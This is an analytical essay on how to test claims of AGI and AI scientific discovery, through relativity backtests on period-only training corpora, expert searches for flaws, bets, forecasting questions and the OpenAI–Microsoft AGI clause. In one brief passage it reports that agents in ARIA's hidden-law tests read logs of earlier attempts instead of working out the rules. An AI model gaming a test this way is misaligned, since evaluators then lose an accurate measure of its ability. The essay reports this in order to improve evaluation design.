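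General relativity also predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues tested this during the solar eclipse of May 29, 1919. Two of their telescopes gave about 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds. A third, whose images were blurred, gave about 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure, and the astronomers gave that result little weight. Later measurements showed that they were right, but in 1919 a sceptic could reasonably have asked for more evidence.

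Some experts remained cautious about relativity, and when Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize, the committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect instead. In 1960, physicists measured how the Earth's gravity changes the frequency of gamma rays. They first detected gravitational waves in 2015, almost a century after Einstein predicted them.

### A dispute over an enzyme system

Biologists can often test a claim much sooner. To test whether a protein is an enzyme, meaning that it speeds up a particular chemical reaction, a laboratory can make the protein, mix it with the chemicals it is supposed to act on and measure what happens. The laboratory can also disable the protein's gene in a living cell and see whether the reaction stops. Other laboratories can then repeat both experiments, but a successful experiment does not show who made the discovery.

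In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *The New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

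The group spent four years on the enzyme system and presumably does not doubt that it exists, so the dispute is about whether the discovery was new and who deserves credit for it. Both accounts could be literally true, because Anthropic said that Claude "helped", and a model can help with a discovery that other people have mostly made. But the claim is much weaker evidence of general intelligence if Claude mainly repeated or rearranged what the group had told it, which would be a form of contamination.

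Sharing findings with a chatbot does not by itself prove that the group's findings reached the later work, because a model does not normally carry information from one user's conversation into another's. They would have had to get there another way, such as through training data or a person who had seen them. Dated conversation logs and the group's laboratory records could show what Claude received and what it added. Anthropic could also give the same model only the material that was public at the time and see whether it found the enzyme system again.

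Searching published papers would be less useful here than it was for the Erdős problems, where people found overlooked solutions in old journals. Laboratories often work on something for years before publishing it. An AI company can therefore search the literature thoroughly, find no precedent and still announce something that another group already knows.

### When to give a verdict

The eclipse came three and a half years after Einstein completed general relativity. If physicists took as long to test Chandrasekaran's theory, they would have a first result in May 2030, but they cannot start until someone finds a measurable prediction. OpenAI released Astra about 13 months after GPT-5, so the company will probably have replaced Astra several times by 2030. A verdict that Astra had contributed to a great discovery would then come too late to help anyone decide how to use or regulate Astra.

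An early verdict can guide such decisions but is more likely to be wrong. In the first two days, people judging the preprint had Chandrasekaran's own account, praise from Altman, criticism from a rival theorist and several assessments written partly by Claude. Anyone who accepted the claim then could have declared AGI because of a circular proof. The failure of earlier theories wasn't a good reason to reject it either, since the same reasoning would reject a correct theory.

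Counting only discoveries that people can check quickly would reduce the delay. Mathematics would qualify, and so would much of biology, if the laboratories kept good records. But quantum gravity, the example Altman and Deutsch agreed on, would not.

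## Rediscovering relativity from old texts

An examiner can avoid this wait by choosing a theory that physicists have already confirmed, as Hassabis proposes. In this kind of test, called a backtest, developers train a system only on text written before a past discovery, then see whether the system makes the discovery itself. A cutoff of 1900 or 1901 would test for special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The Free Press Journal (2026) describes Hassabis's version with a cutoff of 1911, which tests for general relativity, completed in 1915.

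*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the choice of relativity. In July 2026, the paper cited AI systems that had found new solutions and new equations in physics, but none that had successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework, as Einstein did.

### What physicists knew at each cutoff

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through a substance called the ether, much as sound travels through air. In that case, the Earth's motion through the ether should affect how long light takes to cover a given distance. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two perpendicular paths of length L and back. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v, and c is the speed of light, the round trips should take

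along the direction of motion: (2L/c) ÷ (1 − v²/c²)

across it: (2L/c) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

Michelson and Morley found almost no difference between the two travel times. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz preserved the ether theory by proposing that objects shorten in the direction they move. If the first path shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), the two times become equal. At the Earth's orbital speed, the shrinkage is about five parts in a billion.

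By the end of 1900 Lorentz had also introduced "local time", a mathematical device that gave moving objects a different time coordinate, and Henri Poincaré had questioned what it means for distant events to be simultaneous. *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025) describes how the two men published their partial results step by step over more than a decade. Their work led to these equations, which Lorentz published in 1904 and Poincaré put into modern form in June 1905:

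x′ = γ(x − vt) and t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

The Lorentz transformations convert the position and time of an event for one observer into those for another moving at speed v, and they are still the central equations of special relativity. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) points out that Wilhelm Wien restated Lorentz's version in a German journal in July 1904. A model with a cutoff of May 1905 could therefore copy the equations from its training data. To match Einstein, it would still have to derive them from two simple principles and accept that t′, the transformed time, is the time a moving clock really shows. A model with a cutoff of 1900 would also have to find much more of the mathematics.

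*On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) argues that people could have reached special relativity by reasoning available in the 18th and 19th centuries. If so, even a much earlier cutoff might be fair, though that reasoning is far easier to find when one already knows the conclusion.

By 1911 special relativity was already in the literature. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a four-dimensional spacetime in 1908. Einstein had also proposed the equivalence principle, according to which a person in a small closed box cannot tell whether the box is resting on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. He did not yet have the idea that matter curves spacetime, or the equations for calculating how much.

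Shalyt and colleagues stress that Einstein built general relativity from abstract principles, including equivalence, rather than by fitting data about Mercury's orbit. A 1911 corpus therefore contains one of his most important starting points. A slightly later cutoff would give the model far more, because in 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of the theory, though its equations for gravity were wrong.

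| Corpus ends | What the model could read | What it would still have to find |
|---|---|---|
| December 1900 | Michelson and Morley's result, Lorentz's contraction and local time | The 1904 equations, and a reason for them that needs no ether |
| May 1905 | The 1904 equations, Poincaré's statement of the relativity principle | Einstein's derivation and his view of time |
| December 1911 | Special relativity, Minkowski's spacetime, the equivalence principle | Gravity as curved spacetime, and its equations |
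| December 1913 | Einstein and Grossmann's draft theory | The correct equations |

### How to run the test

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose in *The Einstein Test* that developers first commit to a training method, which a committee of scientists, historians and AI experts reviews for bias. The committee reveals which discovery the system has to make only after this review, so the developers cannot tune their method to the answer. This safeguard no longer works for relativity because Hassabis has publicly named it as a test, so a strict committee would add discoveries that nobody has announced as tests.

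The committee then collects everything written before the cutoff. Later knowledge can enter through books misdated in library records, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model they trained on English text from before 1931. They filtered out anachronisms, but the model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also found that modern AI programs for transcribing scanned pages tend to insert modern facts.

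Examiners can look for leaks by asking about later events, as Levine and colleagues did. They can also measure the probability a model assigns to a text. Talkie assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of historical events from after its cutoff, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. Examiners could run the same test on sentences from Einstein's papers. If the model assigns them much higher probabilities than equally technical sentences from other papers published after the cutoff, its training data probably included relativity. This check would miss a subtler bias in the choice of texts, because a committee that knows the answer may collect Lorentz's papers more carefully than those of physicists who turned out to be wrong.

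Modern knowledge can also leak in when a model is trained to answer questions, because developers usually use modern conversations for this training. Levine and colleagues instead used questions and answers from sources such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists after this stage. A modern judge could pass on physics in the same way by giving higher ratings to answers that sound like relativity. Examiners could check for this by asking the physics questions before and after the rating stage.

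Writing the question is also difficult. Benrimoh and colleagues want historians to supply the problems the discoverers faced, without implying that a solution exists. Yet they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Relativity predicts time dilation, but nobody had observed it by 1905, so the question gives away part of the answer. It would be better to describe Michelson and Morley's result and ask what follows from it.

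Even this hint reveals which experiment matters. Examiners could weaken the hint by including other puzzles of the period. In 1911, for example, astronomers could not fully explain Mercury's orbit or the Moon's motion. Explaining Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity, while the Moon's irregularities turned out to come mostly from the Earth's uneven rotation. A model that proposed a new theory of gravity for both would show little insight.

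Einstein's contemporaries could also do experiments. Benrimoh and colleagues would let the system request any experiment that was possible at the time, and have a separate team supply the result. The team would need to keep a record of every exchange, since a helpful remark could steer the system towards the answer.

The examiners must also limit the number of attempts, because an examiner who read thousands of outputs and picked the one that resembled relativity would be doing the hardest part of the work. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) reports small backtests in which models had to find chemical formulas and DNA changes from datasets newer than the models' knowledge. It also shows mathematically that discoveries come mixed with errors. If a fraction γ of a model's plausible new proposals is true, the model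 makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false proposal. When γ is 1%, it makes 99 false proposals for each discovery.

The system should therefore choose one final answer in each run, and the examiners should report every run. In June 2026, ARIA, a British research funding agency, described tests of AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden laws (ARIA, 2026). In one test, it ran each model three times in each world and reported only the best result, which leaves out the failures, as announcements of solved Erdős problems do. ARIA also found that agents sometimes read the logs of earlier attempts instead of working out the rules, so each run should start fresh, with no access to earlier ones.

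Finally, the judges should decide what counts as success before they see any answers. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, similarly committed to a written plan before testing how models reason about invented physics. In a backtest, the judges could also read the model's answers mixed with old ether theories and answers from other models, without knowing the source of each. Otherwise, someone who already knows relativity could easily mistake a vague remark that time depends on the observer for the theory itself.

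General relativity also gives them numbers to check. It implies that Mercury's orbit rotates on each circuit by an extra angle of

6πGM ÷ [c²a(1 − e²)]

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how stretched the orbit is. The formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, which adds up to the 43 per century that astronomers already knew. A model could therefore adjust a wrong theory to match it. The bending of starlight is a better test. In 1911 Einstein still predicted only 0.83 arcseconds, and no text from before the cutoff contains his later figure of 1.75. A model that gave 1.75 with a sound derivation would have done something remarkable, while one that gave the number without a derivation would probably have seen it somewhere.

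### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models of this kind, though most were not trying to rediscover relativity. The table lists each model's number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and the amount of text in its main training data.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900, with some leaks | 3.3 billion | 22 billion |
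| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | about 40 billion |
| History LLMs | 1913 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 0.8 billion | 26.5 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) puts the cost of training GPT-1914, a small model, at only $1,440. The model reproduced the style of its period much better than a modern one but was less coherent. The *History LLMs* have a more useful cutoff for physics, 1913, although that is late enough to include Einstein's draft theory of gravity. Talkie's cutoff comes after both theories of relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later inventions and discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

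They have already run a smaller test of originality, checking whether models trained on no text about digital computers could learn to program from a few examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The only correct programs were one-liners or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

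GPT-1900, a model from the Machina Mirabilis project, comes closest to Hassabis's proposal. Shalyt and colleagues cite the project as a recent attempt at this kind of test. The developer trained one version of GPT-1900 to reason about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot objects and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*.

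That score is not evidence that GPT-1900 discovered 58% of modern physics. The problems specified which observations to consider, and the model's training rewarded it for explaining why the old physics failed. The developer also reported the highest score from any point in training. These three phenomena led physicists to quantum theory and nuclear physics, not to relativity.

The cutoff was not strict either. According to the description of a cleaner version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard model's data included some text from after 1900. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which describes the model underlying the physics versions, lists further training on physics texts from before 1905. Those extra years matter because Lorentz published his equations in 1904. *GPT-1905* openly includes Lorentz's electron theory, but its training text is in English, and much of the debate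 about his work took place in German and French.

There appears to be no published case of a model trained only on old text deriving either theory of relativity.

### BACON and the choice of data

Critics of much older programs made an objection that also applies to giving GPT-1900 the right observations. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues wrote a series of programs called BACON, which searched tables of numbers for laws. One of them found Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to its orbital period, P.

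BACON used simple rules. It divided one quantity by another if they rose together, and multiplied them if one rose as the other fell. If the result was the same in every row, it reported a law. The table applies these rules to four planets, with distances from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance and periods in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
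| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is constant.

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had already done the hard part of BACON's task. Kepler had to work out which quantities mattered, while BACON received a table that contained only those quantities. The three doubted that Kepler would have needed 13 years if someone had given him the same table and told him to look for a formula.

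One reply is that Kepler also had help, since he inherited Tycho Brahe's measurements and Copernicus's arrangement of the planets. Finding the formula is also part of the discovery. When Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary data without labels in a 1990 experiment, four of them found the law. But their success in a laboratory also supports the critics, because it suggests that preparing the table was most of Kepler's achievement.

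The objection applies to newer programs too. Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?* describes a system by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark that recovered 100 formulas from a physics textbook. They generated its data from those formulas, so the system did not have to decide what to measure.

A backtest can answer the objection better than BACON could, because a language model reads millions of pages in which nobody has separated the important facts from the rest. The model still inherits human concepts such as "ether" and "local time", but so did Einstein. This advantage disappears if the examiners put the key observations into the question. According to Shalyt and colleagues, formulating the question "often constitutes the discovery itself". A more demanding backtest would only ask the model what was wrong with the physics of the time.

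### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

BACON found a law in data that people had prepared. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network would find one in data much closer to raw observation. They simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

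Kepler could also predict orbits, but Newton explained them by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance r between them:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

To test whether the network had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that already represented the orbits in terms of forces should have learned this task easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

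They also used a more general method, called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a system's tendency to learn some patterns rather than others when it has little data. The researchers repeatedly trained the network on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on Newtonian quantities such as the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses. If the network had learned to use these quantities, its predictions should have been similar for similar physical situations, but often they were not. In the board game Othello, networks that could predict moves likewise tended to group different boards together if the same moves were legal next.

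This does not prove that neural networks cannot discover laws. The network had to predict orbits, which Kepler's ellipses describe very well without using the concept of force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that forces did not emerge even in a network trained on 20 billion tokens and as large as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The paper also investigates how built-in biases affect what such networks learn. If the network's design is the cause, a different design might succeed.

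But the experiment shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a system has found the underlying law. In a relativity backtest, examiners should therefore ask the model to apply its theory to a new kind of problem. A model that had only learned Lorentz's equations might reproduce them perfectly but be unable to predict whether a travelling twin would age more slowly.

### What a failure or a success would mean

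A failure would be hard to interpret, mainly because there may be too little old text to train a capable model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A corpus that ended in 1900 or 1911 would be smaller. Much of the text is also in poor condition. In their experiments, training on the output of ordinary text-recognition software gave 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

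The mix of facts in the training data may matter as well as the quantity. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that models made more discoveries when more of the facts appeared exactly once. A model trained on old texts could therefore fail because of its corpus, even if the same training method would produce great discoveries from modern data.

Benrimoh and colleagues accept that failing the test proves little, but they do not think the shortage of text excuses a failure entirely. Einstein read far less than any language model does. They argue that if intelligence comes mainly from how a system learns, at least some very capable systems should pass with the texts available at the time.

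A success would be strong evidence for the training method if nothing had leaked. It would be much weaker evidence about any commercial model, because companies train those on different data and often in different ways. After a success, Benrimoh and colleagues would train the winning system on everything known today and give it current problems. If it then proposed a theory of quantum gravity, physicists would face the same long wait to test it as they do with Chandrasekaran's preprint.

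Alternatively, *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes erasing a result from a modern model, together with everything that would let the model recover it, then asking the model to derive the result again from basic assumptions. A program such as Lean could check the answer. This method would suit a mathematical theorem better than relativity, which is used throughout modern physics, from particle accelerators to satellite navigation. Removing all the related knowledge could badly damage the model, while leaving some of it would provide clues.

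Invented worlds like those of ARIA and Zhang avoid this difficulty. Examiners can test current models in them, and no textbook contains the answers. But the designers have to make laws that a system can discover with the tools and time they give it, and the laws of nature may not meet that condition. Shalyt and colleagues point out that AI systems might succeed in invented worlds and historical backtests and still fail to find new theories of the real world. The remaining theories might be too complex to find or too hard to test.

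## Expert searches, bets and contracts that had to say what counts

A system could pass a relativity backtest and still fail at something most people find easy. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want people to search for such failures before anyone declares AGI. The searchers would have to agree on which failures count and when to stop looking. People who bet on AGI, forecast its arrival or write it into a contract have to make similar decisions in advance.

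### How Legg and Hassabis would search for flaws

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises an interview with Hannah Fry in which Legg described his test. A system would first have to pass a comprehensive set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people would then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system. If they found none, it would pass.

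This fits what Legg calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. His "full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. A system could therefore pass his search without making a discovery.

Hassabis would give his few hundred experts only a month or two. He described them on the Lex Fridman Podcast as "the Terence Taos of each subject area". They would quickly notice a bad argument in their own fields, but they would presumably use the system much as a customer does. Legg's teams could also examine the system's internal values and train other programs to attack it, the method that exposed KataGo's weakness. Legg's search would probably be more thorough.

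It would also be harder to arrange. The company would have to show outsiders its most valuable secrets and leave the system unchanged for months. If the company fixed a flaw halfway through, the earlier results would be from an older version of the system.

### What a search without failures proves

Suppose a system fails at a fraction p of the tasks in some large collection, and examiners draw n tasks at random. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

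(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system's failure rate were above the bound, the chance of the search finding no failures would be less than one in twenty. The last column of the table shows how much the bound matters for long jobs.

| Random tasks without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of getting through 1,000 more tasks at that rate |
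|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Less than 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% |

Three hundred experts asking one question each would reach only the top row. Hassabis's battery of tens of thousands of tasks could reach the bottom row only if the system made no mistakes. One failure in 3,000 tasks would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The rule assumes that examiners choose tasks at random, but experts look for weaknesses. An expert who suspects that a system reasons badly about long documents will give it long documents. This finds flaws more effectively, but the failure rate on those tasks no longer estimates the failure rate in ordinary use.

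Random testing has the opposite problem. If one task in a million triggers a serious fault, 3,000 random tasks have only a 0.3% chance of including that task, but anyone who learns about the fault can trigger it every time. KataGo had a fault of this kind, because ordinary games hardly ever produced the ring that triggered it.

Experts' questions are not independent either. One expert's ten questions are likely to resemble each other, and experts in the same field have read about the same famous failures. If each expert sets m tasks and the results of those tasks have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent tasks is roughly

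n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose 300 experts set ten tasks each, and the correlation between results on the same expert's tasks is 0.5. The 3,000 tasks then give only as much information as about 545 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. Examiners could not measure this correlation if the system failed no tasks, because the results would not vary. They would have to estimate it from earlier systems that did fail.

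### Flaws that ordinary people would also have

Someone who makes a mistake on one task in a thousand has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a mistake. A rule that allowed no failures would therefore disqualify about 95% of people that careful, and most people are less careful.

To define an "obvious flaw" more fairly, examiners could count a failure only if at least 95% of a sample of adults succeed at the same task under the same conditions. They could then give the tasks that qualify to a second group of people and require the system to fail no more often than this group does. ARC Prize keeps a game if at least two of about ten people can finish it. That rule would be far too weak here, because most people might have the "flaw".

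The examiners could also mix in answers from human volunteers without telling the experts which answers were human. If the experts found obvious flaws in the volunteers' answers as often as in the AI's, their standard would be too strict for a test of human-level ability.

### Chollet's criterion

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, proposes a search with no time limit. He would consider AGI reached once people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* quotes a broader criterion from ARC Prize, based on whether anyone can still find "problems that humans can do and AI cannot". This would include problems only a few specialists can solve, so a machine could meet Chollet's criterion and still fail the broader one.

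The criterion explains why ARC Prize did not declare AGI in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC Prize's first set of puzzles. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reports that o3 scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles for $6,677, and 91.5% with about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize could still devise puzzles that people solved and AI did not, and it built two more tests from them. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the third test left far fewer such puzzles to devise, but only among small games with fixed rules. Failures on the planned innovation test, which Case and Danger call ARC-AGI-4, would count under Chollet's criterion only if ordinary people found the tasks easy.

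One advantage of the criterion is that nobody has to agree on a list of abilities. A system doesn't qualify if it reliably fails even one task that people reliably find easy. Showing that no such task exists is much harder, because if ten people look for a week and find nothing, they may not have looked hard enough.

It also matters whether physical tasks count. If they do, a system that does all intellectual work better than people could be disqualified because it can't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even if they don't, one odd weakness in perception could disqualify it for years. The criterion is therefore likely to produce few false positives but possibly many false negatives.

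### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, has tried several times to arrange a bet about AGI. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022), he and Wadhwa challenged Musk to a bet on five tasks, of which AI would have to do three. On December 30, 2024, Marcus agreed to a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and say that success at eight would be "strong evidence" of the "general" in AGI.

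Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. The table shortens their wording and adds a rough assessment of the evidence in late 2026, though only the bet's judges can decide.

| Task | Human standard | Claim to success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Ordinary adult | Plausible |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Plausible |
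| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adult | Plausible |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Strong, but partial |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Plausible |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description | Expert | Uncertain |
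| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient humans | Weak |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most proficient humans | Weak |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Most proficient humans | Disputed |
| 10. Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient humans | Strong |

Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that it can do the fourth task. But that task covers "almost any" video game, including fast, three-dimensional ones, and ARC Prize's games advance only when the player acts.

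The tenth task has become easier in two ways. AI systems have written very long proofs in Lean, including Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Marcus and Brundage also narrowed the task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The papers must now rely on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that examiners can trace back to those libraries with limited extra reading. To pass, a system must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. A system that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing, and passing would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

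Reliability is also the main doubt about the films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, but a brief fails if it cites even one invented case. If a model invents 1% of its citations, a brief with 30 citations has about a 26% chance of including at least one invented case. The programming task is even stricter, because passing thousands of checks doesn't prove that a program has no bugs.

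Because the threshold is eight, an AI that could do everything except the three prize-calibre tasks (the books, the screenplays and the discoveries) would have seven successes, and Brundage would lose. Marcus and Brundage therefore combined a test battery with a breakthrough test, perhaps without intending to. One reader commented on their post that doing any of these three tasks would show much more than AGI.

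The discovery task looks like Brundage's best chance. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #189*, OpenAI's October 2026 release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. The Riemann proof came a few weeks later. But the bet allows only "little or no human involvement", and Alpöge chose the strategy for the Riemann proof. OpenAI says its model worked almost alone, but nobody outside the company has been able to confirm this. The judges would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery of Nobel calibre, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

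The judges, whom Marcus and Brundage choose together, can consult anyone and take months to decide. Ten separate systems would not qualify, but developers may adapt one system to each task at modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges may even count a task that no system has yet performed if they think one could do it at a similarly modest cost. This rule avoids penalising AI for tasks with no commercial value, but the judges may have to decide what a system could have done.

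If Brundage wins, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, a bettor who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. But both men have promised to donate their share whoever wins, so charities will receive $22,000, and the winner gains only some prestige and the right to choose the charities.

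In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. That forecast predates almost all the evidence in the table. Marcus still uses the list as his standard, and according to AGI Society, he cited it in response to Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

### The Metaculus question

In August 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus opened *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To count, a single system must be able to do all of the following:

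- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic equipment;
- average at least 90% on a set of exam questions that Hendrycks and colleagues compiled;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one answer per problem.

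Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question copied from another forecasting site, says that four specialised programs merely bundled together would not qualify. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning about an exam question or describe its progress while it builds the car.

The system must pass all four tests, so a machine that solved every open problem in mathematics would not qualify if it couldn't assemble the Ferrari. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks partly because they did not want their bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

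The wording has also changed. Manifold's version requires at least 75% in every exam subject as well as a 90% average, but a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. The exam has 57 subjects, so under the newer wording a system could score zero in one subject and still pass with 92% in all the others. Dropping the 75% minimum matters little if systems would mainly have missed it because of faulty questions, but it could also hide a real gap in a system's knowledge.

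The system must "reliably" pass the Turing test, but a single well-designed demonstration is enough. A developer could therefore arrange several tests and publicise only the one that went well.

Metaculus can resolve the question if someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, if the system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it does, or if a committee decides by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. For its question about a weaker form of AGI, Metaculus uses a committee like this only to settle disputes. Relying on the developers' statement is the most worrying option because developers benefit from the publicity. But Greg Brockman's remark that AGI had arrived shouldn't be enough, since it did not mention any of the four tests.

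The answer will be the date when the successful system was first described to the public, so if a committee decided in 2028 that a system announced in 2026 had met the criteria, the answer would be a date in 2026. In March 2026, about 1,800 forecasters collectively estimated September 2032. Some of them may expect AI to pass the intellectual tests much sooner and the model car test to delay the date.

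Others doubt that passing all four tests is enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* puts the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, though very few people have traded on it. Its author worries that a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself might pass. The market's resolution depends on whether he feels comfortable calling the successful system AGI, so it replaces four fairly precise tests with one person's opinion.

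### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

In 2019, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies", so somebody would eventually have to decide when AGI had arrived. A disagreement about that could have affected a great deal of money. Willison (2026) traces the arrangement from 2019 until it ended in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

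OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify a test. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A narrow but very popular product might meet this financial definition, while a general system that OpenAI gave away might never do so.

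On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms. If it declared that it had reached AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The panel's decision would affect several of Microsoft's rights:

| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Revenue-sharing agreement | When the panel verified AGI |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
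| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to offering its models through Azure | At AGI |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | In 2032, whether or not AGI had arrived |

The companies did not publish the panel's criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* also criticized them for not naming its members or clearly defining AGI. The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, so one did exist, but they still didn't say what it was.

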